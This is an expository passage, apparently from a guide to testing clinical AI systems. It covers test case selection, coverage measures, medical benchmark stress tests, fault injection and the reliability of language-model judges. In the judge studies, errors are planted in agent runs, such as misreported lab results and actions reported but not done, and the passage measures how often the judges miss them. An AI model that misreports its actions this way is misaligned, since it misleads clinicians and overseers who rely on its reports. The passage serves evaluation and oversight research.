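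*Reweighting* gets both from one set. The team selects cases at random but gives uncertain ones a higher chance, and then counts each failure as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose a classifier is uncertain about 100 of 1,000 scans:

| Group | Scans | Labelled | Chance of selection | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
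| Uncertain | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Confident | 900 | 90 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |

The estimated failure rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Without the weights it would be 22 in 140, or 16%.

Reweighting works only if every scan has some chance of selection. If the team labels just the 140 most uncertain scans, the other 860 have no chance, and no calculation can account for the failures among them. A very small chance is almost as bad. In the example above, each failure found among the confident scans stands for ten, so it moves the estimate by one percentage point. If the team had labelled only nine confident scans, each failure among them would have moved it by ten points.

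*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing cases for models that classify computer code, measuring how many failures each found and how well it estimated accuracy. The table shows some of the results with 200 labels on one task, detecting code that its programmers had marked as needing improvement. Every method in the table except random sampling uses a score based on distance from the training examples.

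| Selection method | Failures found | Typical error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 80 | 0.034 |
| Random sample within groups of similar risk (KCenterHT) | 80 | 0.021 |
| More labels for groups with more failures so far (MCUCB) | 126 | 0.040 |
| Adaptive search for likely failures (DeepEST) | 119 | 0.083 |
| Unequal chances with a fixed sample size (Pivotal) | 62 | 0.230 |

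Sampling within groups gave the best estimate but found no more failures than a plain random sample. MCUCB came closest to both estimating accurately and finding failures, but its advantage did not carry over to every task. On another task, the Pivotal method's error was about 0.28, compared with 0.034 for a random sample. Asgari and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on the task and the model. Most of these models were wrong on at least a quarter of cases, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a clinical product that fails on 1%.

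For a clinical team, a separate random sample is usually the safer choice because it needs no weights and an outside reviewer can easily check it. Sampling within groups is a reasonable refinement, similar to how a team already gives each entry in the specification its own share of the labels.

### Many failures with one cause

Many wrong outputs may come from a single problem, so the number of failures found can overstate how much the team has learned. Suppose an MRI copilot misses 1,000 tumours: 950 because a scanner's new software changed the contrast, 30 near metal implants, and 20 in unusually young patients. Labelling cases in an order that finds ten failures from each cause would reveal all three problems, while an order that finds 300 contrast failures and nothing else would reveal only one.

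For this reason, *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) calls it "highly misleading" to compare methods by their number of failures. The paper groups failures with a procedure from earlier research. A separate image network turns each misclassified picture into a list of numbers, an algorithm clusters pictures with similar numbers, and people check the clusters by eye. Each cluster counts as one cause, and a method has found that cause if it selects at least one picture from the cluster.

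The CAFD method predicts failures partly from the content of an image. For each concept, such as an object or a setting, it calculates the model's error rate on training images containing that concept. It combines this rate with the model's uncertainty and with distances to other images. Across three models and a range of budgets, CAFD improved the share of causes of failure found by an average of 18.3%. CAFD takes its concepts from a database of everyday scenes, so a radiology version would need terms such as "pacemaker" or "surgical clip".

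The clusters are only a guess at the causes, because the copilot can miss similar-looking tumours for different reasons, and one software fault can affect very different images. A team can test a suspected cause by changing it alone. If the copilot finds the tumours again once the old contrast is restored, the new software caused the misses by changing the contrast.

Liu and colleagues use a simpler count, in which each pair of true and predicted classes is one type of failure. On a dataset with 100 classes, their method found 374 types with 5% of the labels, compared with 360 for the Gini score. This count is nearly useless for a classifier that only decides whether a tumour is present, because there are only two types of failure, a missed tumour and a false alarm. For clinical systems, it makes more sense to sort failures by the degradation mechanisms in the specification and have an expert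 look for others.

Counting causes is also a better way to decide when to stop searching. If experts find 20 failures in a random sample and sort them into seven causes, three of which appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 15% (3/20) of further failures will have a cause that isn't on the list. If every cause has appeared several times, further labelling will mostly find causes the team already knows. The estimate doesn't work for a prioritised set, because the ordering may favour some causes and hide others.

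The number of failures per cause still matters for repairs. The copilot's contrast problem accounts for 95% of the missed tumours, so the developer should fix it first. But the experts can confirm the problem by labelling a few dozen scans, and their remaining labels would be more useful on scans from other machines.

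## Measuring what a test suite covers

Once a team has built its suite, it needs to know what the suite leaves untested. The usual measure is *coverage*, which is a fraction:

coverage = items the suite exercises / items in the chosen set

A coverage percentage means little until the team names the set it is measured against. A suite might cover every entry in a specification but only half the possible pairs of conditions, so its coverage could be 100% or 50%, depending on the set.

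### Coverage of the specification

The simplest way to measure a test suite's coverage is against the list of entries in the robustness specification. For each entry, the team records which test cases exercise it. Any entry without a test case is a gap in coverage. If a test case matches no entry, either the case is unnecessary or the specification is missing something.

A plain count gives every entry equal weight. The three pharmacy entries that the team scored for risk were drug interactions (0.20), typing errors (0.04) and non-existent drugs (0.04), which add up to 0.28. A suite that omits drug interactions covers two of the three entries, or 67%. If the entries are weighted by risk, the same suite covers 0.08 of 0.28, or 29%.

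The weighted figure depends on the disputed severity weights. With the second pharmacist's weight of 10 for a missed interaction, the same suite covers 80% of the risk. A team should therefore also report the plain count.

A single conversation about warfarin and ibuprofen would raise both figures to 100%. An entry should therefore count as covered only when the suite has as many cases as the specification requires, such as the 299 altered conversations in the pharmacy test. Even then, the figures don't account for conditions that nobody listed. The published chatbot specification has no entry for patient groups, so a suite could cover all nine entries without including any older patients.

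### Coverage of combinations

Some failures need two or more conditions at once. *Combination coverage* is the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in at least one test case. Suppose a team describes each MRI scan by three factors with two values each:

- scanner: old (0) or new (1)
- patient: still (0) or moving (1)
- contrast agent: absent (0) or present (1)

The code 011 then means an old scanner, a moving patient and a contrast agent. The factors can be paired in three ways, each with four combinations of values, which gives 12 pairs of values. Each scan covers three of them. The scans 000 and 111 together cover six pairs, or 50%, and the scans 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover all 12. But those four are only half of the eight possible three-way combinations. If the system fails only when a patient moves on the new scanner with a contrast agent, these four scans would miss the problem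 despite covering every pair.

Evidence that this measure predicts how many faults a suite finds comes mainly from ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared coverage with the share of known faults found for 295,624 test suites across eight open-source programs. Three-way coverage was one of the best predictors. It accounted for 59% of the variation in faults found on average, but this ranged from 0% to 95% across 32 test scenarios. One-way coverage was less useful because a suite of two cases could already cover more than half of the values.

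The average probably makes the measure look better than it is. The suites had between 2 and 50 cases, and a larger suite usually covers more combinations and finds more faults, whether or not one causes the other. For three of the programs, the fault records also defined each fault by the combinations that trigger it, so covering a combination was the same as finding its fault. That doesn't hold for a learned model, where one case per pair is too few.

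### Combinations that occur in use but not in the suite

Many possible combinations rarely or never occur in a hospital. *Set-difference coverage* compares the suite with real data instead of with every possibility. Despite its name, it measures what is missing, so lower is better:

missing share = combinations in use but not in the suite / combinations in use

Suppose the suite contains 000 and 111, and last month's scans were all of types 000, 001 and 011. Those three types contain seven different pairs. The suite lacks three of them: the old scanner with a moving patient, the old scanner with a contrast agent, and a still patient with a contrast agent. The missing share is 3/7, or 43%. Adding one scan of type 001 and one of type 011 would reduce it to zero. The calculation doesn't need expert labels as long as the hospital records the factors with each scan.

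Researchers have mostly tested the measure by comparing test data with training data, rather than a test suite with data from use. In the rotated-digit experiment by Cody and colleagues, the classifier did much worse on images containing a pair of features absent from the training images, which supports using missing pairs to pick out difficult cases. But the share of missing pairs didn't predict the overall error rate in this experiment. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of pairs in the rotated images that were absent from training stayed between 5% and 10%. The opposite measure, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images, rose from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell.

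Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, applied this opposite measure to six public datasets, including one on breast tumours. They trained three types of classifier on each dataset and compared the test cases each classifier got right with those it got wrong. The two groups differed in how many training combinations they lacked in 17 of the 18 dataset-classifier pairs, and Cody and Freeman conclude that the measure can anticipate errors.

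A simpler explanation is that a small group of cases contains fewer combinations than a large one, and the errors were usually the smaller group. The exception was a classifier with 48% accuracy, so its two groups were almost equal in size, which fits this explanation. The digit experiment is better evidence because it compared accuracy on images with and without new pairs.

A team can also use missing combinations to decide what to label next. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) chooses training cases by giving each unlabelled case a score that rises with the number of combinations it would add, then multiplying that score by the model's uncertainty. The method came first in six trials, and the best existing method came first in seven. A tester could use the same score to fill gaps in a suite.

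### Coverage weighted by how often conditions occur

Set-difference coverage gives the same weight to a pair that occurs once a year as to one that occurs every day. Wiesbrock makes this objection to combination testing in general.

Wiesbrock's alternative is a *probabilistically extended ontology*. The ontology is a structured description of the operating conditions that divides all possible situations into classes, and the extension gives each class a probability. If three in seven pet photographs show a dog and a third of those dogs are black, about one test image in seven should show a black dog. Testers draw cases at random in these proportions, so the share that fail estimates the failure rate in use.

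Coverage can also be weighted by the same probabilities. Suppose 20% of a hospital's scans come from the new scanner, 10% show a moving patient and 30% use a contrast agent, and these three conditions are independent. Type 000 then makes up 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 50.4% of scans, and type 111 makes up 0.6%. The table shows how three small suites score with different sets.

| Scans in the suite | Single values (6) | Pairs (12) | Three-way combinations (8) | Share of scans in use |
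|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 51% |
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 000, 001 | 67% | 42% | 25% | 72% |

The last suite has the lowest pair coverage but represents the most patients. It includes no scans from the new scanner, so a team that relied only on the final column could miss a failure affecting a fifth of its scans.

Conditions in a hospital are seldom independent. If staff used the new scanner only for scans with a contrast agent, that pair would make up 20% of all scans, instead of the 6% expected if the two were independent. A table with a probability for every combination quickly becomes too large to maintain, so in Wiesbrock's method the modeller states how common each value is and describes the dependencies as functions, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities.

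The modeller must also decide how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. If a copilot misses 5% of tumours when patients move slightly and 40% when they move a lot, "moving" is too broad a class, because a suite that tested only slight movements would seem to cover large ones too. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly apply this rule systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

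The detailed example in Wiesbrock's report is an automated train, so a clinical team would have to find its own classes and frequencies. Khlaaf proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general, and noted that existing ones described features such as roads and weather. For medicine, scan records and prescription data could supply many of the frequencies.

Weighting by frequency has the same drawback as ranking by frequency, since a rare but deadly drug interaction adds almost nothing to the total. A team can test such conditions more often than they occur, then reweight the results to estimate the failure rate.

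### Coverage inside a neural network

Software engineers often measure which lines of a program their tests run. This is uninformative for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed counting neurons, the small units whose outputs combine to produce the network's answer. *Neuron coverage* is the percentage of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test case. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons. Later versions divide each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and count the sections that the tests reach, or count outputs outside that range.

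Neuron coverage treats a neuron like a line of code, where a bug stays hidden until a test runs the line. But a wrong diagnosis usually comes from many neurons acting together, and each of them may also be active when the model is right.

Studies have repeatedly found neuron coverage to be a poor guide to failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that early successes came from deliberately searching for inputs that fool the model, not from higher coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage revealed fewer defects and looked less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep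 Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test inputs with the number of faults each set revealed, and also concluded that coverage was not a good indicator.

Most of this work used images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined language models and separated the effect of errors on coverage from that of new inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then made two versions of each text with small changes, such as a misspelling, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it misclassified. Adding the misclassified versions raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the correctly classified ones. In BERT, the original texts had already activated every neuron at the lowest threshold, so no misclassified text could have raised coverage at that threshold.

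Ren and colleagues found that coverage rose with the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations on one measure of variety and in 30 on another. Low neuron coverage may therefore indicate that a test suite is narrow, but a team can see that more easily from a list of the scanners and patient groups it includes.

Some newer coverage measures are not fractions. A leading one, NLC, is based on how much neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage measure should never fall when testers add a case, should not depend on the order of the cases, and should have a known maximum. They show that NLC has none of these properties.

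If two test cases produce outputs of 10 and −10 in one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding cases with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the original cases. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any case that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order in which cases are added. It ends at 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, but at 100 if 10 and −10 come first, because the later cases are ignored. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%.

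The specification and combination measures have all three properties as long as the set stays fixed. They also work without access to the model's internals, which a hospital rarely has. A clinical team therefore has little reason to use neuron coverage.

### What medical benchmarks cover

A test can also appear to cover a skill without requiring it. For example, a model may be able to answer a benchmark's questions about medical images from the text alone, without interpreting the images. Gu, Fu and colleagues checked this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), using five stress tests on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5, one of six models they tested.

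| Stress test | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the image | NEJM 80.9%, JAMA 86.6% | NEJM 67.6%, JAMA 82.9% |
| 2. Remove the image from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said require it | 66.3% | 37.7% (chance is 20%) |
| 3. Shuffle the answer options | 37.7% without image, 66.3% with it | 32.0% without image, 70.9% with it |
| 4. Replace all four wrong options with options from other questions | 37.7% without image, 66.3% with it | 20.0% without image, 90.9% with it |
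| 5. Swap the image for one that makes a different option correct (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The first test is the most relevant to coverage. GPT-5 kept almost all of its JAMA score without seeing any images, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. The fourth test suggests how a model can beat chance without the image. The model's advantage over chance disappeared when the wrong options were unrelated to the question, so it had probably been using the original options as a clue.

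Some of the other results are less clear. Chance could explain much of GPT-5's drop in the third test, which was ten questions out of 175, though Gu and colleagues treat the drop in that test as a sign that models rely on the position of the answers. They attribute an eight-question rise in GPT-5's score with images partly to chance. They also acknowledge that the new images in the fifth test may simply have been harder to interpret. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones, but the weaknesses in the questions remain.

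Gu and colleagues also asked three clinicians to rate what six benchmarks demand, scoring each from 1 to 3 on ten dimensions. Five dimensions concerned reasoning: the number of steps, clinical context, change over time, uncertainty, and the effect on decisions. The other five concerned images: whether the text alone is enough, the detail needed, location, sensitivity to image quality, and comparison between views. Agreement between the clinicians was moderate to strong.

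| Benchmark | Reasoning demands | Image demands |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM | High | High |
| JAMA | Substantial | Low (text is mostly enough) |
| VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA, MIMIC-CXR | Low | Depend on the image |
| OmniMedVQA | Low | Low |

A team can also check that its test suite covers these dimensions. The MRI copilot's specification includes comparing up to five images, so its suite needs cases that score 3 for comparison between views. The average score over all six benchmarks could be high even if few questions required such a comparison. Removing the image is also a quick check on any suite meant to test image reading, because the original labels still apply.

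### The share of cases a model answers

In the second stress test, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, which was arguably the right response to a question about a missing scan. Researchers who study models that can decline a case also use "coverage" to mean the share of cases the model answers. *Answer rate* is a clearer name for this.

Specification coverage describes the test suite and is independent of the answer rate, which describes the copilot. If a suite exercises all ten entries in the copilot's specification and the copilot declines 200 of 1,000 scans, specification coverage is 100% and the answer rate is 80%.

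A low answer rate can weaken the evidence for an entry. Suppose the suite has 300 scans with motion artefacts and the copilot declines 240 of them. Even if it makes no errors on the other 60, the upper limit on its failure rate when it does answer is about 5%, not the 1% the team planned for. The team should report the answer rate for each entry and check whether the refusals were justified.

### Why high coverage does not show that a suite finds failures

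Coverage measures which conditions the tests include, but not whether the tests would detect a failure. Suppose two teams use the same 299 conversations about drug interactions. One team has pharmacists read every answer. The other uses software that passes any answer containing the word "pharmacist", including "Your pharmacist can supply the ibuprofen today." Both suites have the same coverage, but the second would pass some dangerous advice.

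The cases may also be too easy. If every patient in the suite writes "I take warfarin, and I know it interacts with ibuprofen", the suite covers the entry without testing whether the chatbot can spot the interaction for itself.

Coverage is even less reliable when a team has to reach a target, because the team can raise the figure without improving the tests. One way is to shrink the set of items to be covered. The six MRI factors in the earlier budget example form 8,640 combinations, so a suite of 960 different combinations, all with mild artefacts, covers 11%. If the team merges the three levels of artefact severity into one, only 2,880 combinations remain, and the same suite covers 33%. Declaring awkward combinations invalid or dropping a difficult entry also shrinks the set. Another way to raise the figure is to add one easy case for each uncovered item.

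The team should fix the set of items to be covered and the number of cases per item before testing, and give a reason for every later exclusion, so that the coverage figure is harder to inflate. Reviewers should also see the list of uncovered items, since "no scans of moving patients on the new scanner" is more useful than "92% covered".

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a suite can't reveal a failure that occurs only under conditions it doesn't include. To check whether the suite detects failures under the conditions it does include, a team has to run it on systems with known faults, for example ones created by fault injection.

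## Measuring whether a test suite finds the failures that matter

Fault injection means planting known errors and counting how many a suite catches. It shows only whether the suite can find the kinds of error the team thought to plant. To learn whether the suite predicts how the system will fail with real patients, the team has to compare test results with what happens in use. The team can't answer either question with coverage or APFD, because neither metric checks the test oracle.

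### Planting errors

Fault injection comes from mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward helped to establish in 1978. An engineer makes a small change to a program and reruns the tests. Suppose a dosing program halves the dose when a patient's kidney function is below 30, and the engineer changes this to "30 or below". If every test still passes, the suite has no test patient whose kidney function is exactly 30. The suite's *mutation score* is the share of planted changes that make at least one test fail.

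A neural network has no such line to change, but a team can damage other parts of the system. For example, it could remove ten drugs from the interaction database that the pharmacy chatbot uses, then run the suite. This tests both the cases and the oracle, because a suite that has no cases involving those drugs will miss the fault. The team could also damage the outputs by deleting the warfarin warning from answers that pharmacists have approved. This tests only the oracle, but it shows which errors the oracle misses.

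Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested whether language models acting as judges would notice errors planted in the outputs of agents that work in health records. Two agents attempted the 300 physician-written tasks in MedAgentBench, a simulated record system, and 15 extra tasks on replacing magnesium or potassium. Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, which compared each step with the record, and added scripted runs to fill the gaps. This gave 193 correct runs, from which Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies with one error each.

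### Paired discrimination

Six judges, all open-weight models that anyone can download, assessed the correct and faulty runs separately. The share of faulty runs that a judge flags is a poor measure by itself, because a judge that flags everything catches every error. Ghafouri therefore uses *paired discrimination*, following Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*:

paired discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the correct run flagged) / all pairs

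Suppose a judge assesses 60 pairs. It flags only the faulty run in 40 of them, only the correct run in 4, and both or neither in the other 16. Its paired discrimination is (40 − 4)/60 = 0.60. Paired discrimination always equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged. If the judge flagged both runs in 10 of the 16 remaining pairs, it flagged 50 faulty runs (83%) and 14 correct ones (23%), a difference of 0.60.

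A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0. With only sixty pairs, the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.75.

Mohammadi's experiment shows that a detection rate can be misleading. In a simulated customer-support desk, one judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of error that left the reply unchanged. But it saw the same text for the correct runs and flagged them just as often, so it had not detected the errors.

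### What the judges caught

Ghafouri's judges had the same problem when they saw only the task and the agent's final answer. When told to assess the run in general, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not tell correct runs from faulty ones. The table shows how giving the judges more information helped when they were told to check each step.

| Information shown to the judge | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
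|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judge the record's responses raised paired discrimination by 0.39 across all errors. The gain was 0.64 for misreported results, because a judge can't tell that an agent misquoted a potassium level without seeing the real one. Adding the agent's reasoning gave no further benefit overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported results by 0.18, possibly because a plausible explanation made the wrong number look right.

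The next table compares the judges with the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker. The judges had all the information, and the last column shows how often a majority flagged the run.

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Grader | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
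| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Result misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. It only compares answers with a reference and applies rules to the orders, so an agent that ordered potassium without looking up the patient's level would get full marks if it guessed correctly.

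The checker and the judges missed different errors. Flagging a run when either the checker or most judges reported an error caught 97% of the planted errors, without using the benchmark's reference answers. Adding more judges helped much less because they tended to make the same mistakes. The best single judge had a paired discrimination of 0.81, and all six together reached about 0.85.

Medical training didn't guarantee a better judge either. MedGemma 27B scored 0.73, while Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size, scored 0.81. MedGemma was also the only judge to miss tenfold overdoses, passing four out of nine. Ghafouri read 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway.

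### How far planted errors can be trusted

Every agent run in the correct set had already passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The 97% is good evidence of how many planted errors the combination catches, but the study doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise in a hospital.

False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% of runs did, 63% would be correct.

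The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of errors that Ghafouri planted. Misreported results made up 14% of the faulty runs, and most judges missed them. If they made up half of all errors in a hospital, the majority of judges would catch about 65% of errors instead of 87%. A team should therefore report detection separately for each type of error and, if it knows how often each type occurs in use, weight the types by that frequency.

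Many of the runs were also tidier than real ones. Scripts produced 32 of the 34 correct runs that involved medication orders, and each faulty run had only one error. Ghafouri assigned each error's severity by rule, without clinicians' review. Only 12 errors were in the most severe category, which is too few to show how often judges miss such errors.

At least one of the planted errors also occurs naturally. The grader accepted 587 of the agents' original runs, and the checker flagged nine of them. In all nine, the agent was right to order nothing but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

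Realistic errors can be difficult to plant. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts completely from clinical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. When an attempt failed, it was usually because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A suite that contains only clean deletions leaves out the harder cases.

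### A suite is no better than its oracle

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives unsafe advice in 2% of conversations about drug interactions. With a perfect oracle, it has a 0.2% chance of passing the test of 299 conversations with no failures found. If the oracle detects only 35% of unsafe answers, as the majority of judges did with misreported results, the chance of passing on the same cases is about 50 times as high, at 12%.

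Automated judges are attractive because they are faster than experts. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in health care, describes one that assessed a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. The judge's scores agreed well with the physicians' (correlation of about 0.82).

LLM judges do best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 specific checklist items.

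A judge can also have high agreement with experts without detecting any unsafe answers. If 6.7% of answers are unsafe, a judge that passes every answer agrees with experts 93.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and would be zero for that judge. The surgery judge had a kappa of 0.85, so its agreement was well above chance. Measured agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

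#### Missing information

Fox and colleagues, whose company runs such judges, tested them on notes that AI systems draft from consultations. Earlier audits had found that 54–86% of the errors in such notes were omissions. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty note the lower score, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79–0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50–0.63 when a fact was missing.

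Rewording the instructions and taking several votes didn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version still caught only 25% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another caught 37% but wrongly flagged 6.2%.

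Unsafe answers in the pharmacy test often fail to mention the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. The team should therefore ask its judge whether the answer warns of bleeding and whether it sends the patient to a pharmacist, not whether it is complete.

Clinicians' notes aren't a reliable answer key either. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections against the recorded consultations, and every note had at least one important discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

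#### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

Judges are sometimes too strict about overall safety and sometimes too lenient. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge called 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while a majority of physicians judged only 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every answer that the physicians considered unsafe, but only 15% of its warnings were right. The judges in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) were also stricter than clinicians on safety. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so their agreement with each other did not prove that they were right.

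A strict judge can be useful for screening if experts have time to read what it flags. A lenient one is more dangerous because nobody reads the answers it wrongly passes. Since a judge can be strict on one criterion and lenient on another, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking it against physicians on each criterion separately. It cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

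In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) asked what would change if a hospital replaced its experts with a large language model judge. They used German clinical texts and six open-weight models, and chose a well-performing judge for each task. Replacing the experts changed 57% of ratings and 42% of the winners in pairwise comparisons. The judge chosen for finding errors missed 10% of those that experts considered major or critical, and raised many false alarms.

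Some of the judges' biases had nothing to do with medicine. Reversing the order of two discharge summaries changed a judge's choice in 17–34% of cases, depending on the model. Experts preferred the human-written summary 85% of the time, but the chosen judge did so only 66% of the time. On rating scales, judges differed most from the experts on texts where the experts all agreed, so ambiguity can't explain their disagreement.

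More capable models may have similar problems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), three commercial models and medical specialists compared the same answers. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.2), compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In their review of 49 health-care studies, Li and colleagues warn that a judge and a chatbot built on the same family of models can lack the same information. If a new drug interaction is missing from both, the judge will pass the chatbot's mistake about it. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts who could have caught such a mistake.

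Experts can be unreliable as well. In the study with the strict judge, one physician called 5.8% of answers unsafe in one set and 87.8% in another, and wrote nearly identical comments throughout the second set. The researchers excluded the second set. A team can detect such problems early by planting a few errors in the cases its experts review.

### Estimating the failure rate with an imperfect judge

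Paired discrimination can also help a team to correct a judge's results. Let p be the true failure rate, f the share of acceptable outputs that the judge wrongly flags, and D its paired discrimination. The judge flags a share f of all outputs even if none are failures, and each failure raises its chance of flagging by D:

share flagged = f + p × D

p = (share flagged − f) / D

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe conversations and catches 85% of unsafe ones, so D, the difference between the two rates, is 0.80. If it flags 9% of the pharmacy chatbot's conversations, the estimated failure rate is (0.09 − 0.05)/0.80, or 5%.

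This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. If the judge catches only 45% of real errors, D falls to 0.40 and the estimate doubles to 10%.

The correction also works poorly for rare failures. With D at 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge would flag 5.8% of conversations from a chatbot at the pharmacy test's limit of 1% unsafe conversations, compared with 5% from a chatbot with none. If the true false-alarm rate were 6%, even a chatbot with no unsafe conversations would appear to exceed the limit. For a threshold this low, experts should read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others.

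### Comparing tests with real patients

A test suite can have an excellent oracle and still measure the wrong thing. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on the records of 277 patients in north-west England to find problems with each patient's medicines and suggest what to do about them. An experienced clinician graded the model's output.

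| Standard | Patients who met it |
|---|---|
| Model flags a patient who has a problem | 206 of 206 |
| Model also identifies all the problems correctly | 121 of 206 |
| Model also suggests the right action | 71 of 206 |
| Model flags nothing when there is no problem | 59 of 71 |

The model would have scored 95.7% on a test that measured only whether it flagged the right patients. But its output was completely correct for just 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). The researchers deliberately included many complicated cases, so 46.9% isn't the rate for ordinary patients.

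The failures also differed from those a medical exam would find. Of the 178 that Normand and colleagues counted, only 25 were factual errors. In the other 153, the model applied its knowledge badly. For example, it flagged two strengths of the blood-pressure drug ramipril as an accidental duplicate, when the patient needed both tablets to make up the right dose. It also advised restarting several heart medicines in a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier, which the clinician considered inappropriate for her.

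An experienced clinician rated the likely harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, and judged that 92% of the failures would cause no harm or mild harm. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart drug immediately, could have caused severe harm. If a test suite counts all failures equally, the score could improve after dozens of harmless failures are fixed, even if that one remains.

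The study has limitations. The clinician saw the model's output before grading it, which probably made the model look better. When the researchers reran the model, its answers varied enough that they would have expected about 88% agreement on whether a patient had a problem, but they observed 95.7%. The model also worked from past records, and nobody acted on its advice.

#### What clinicians reject

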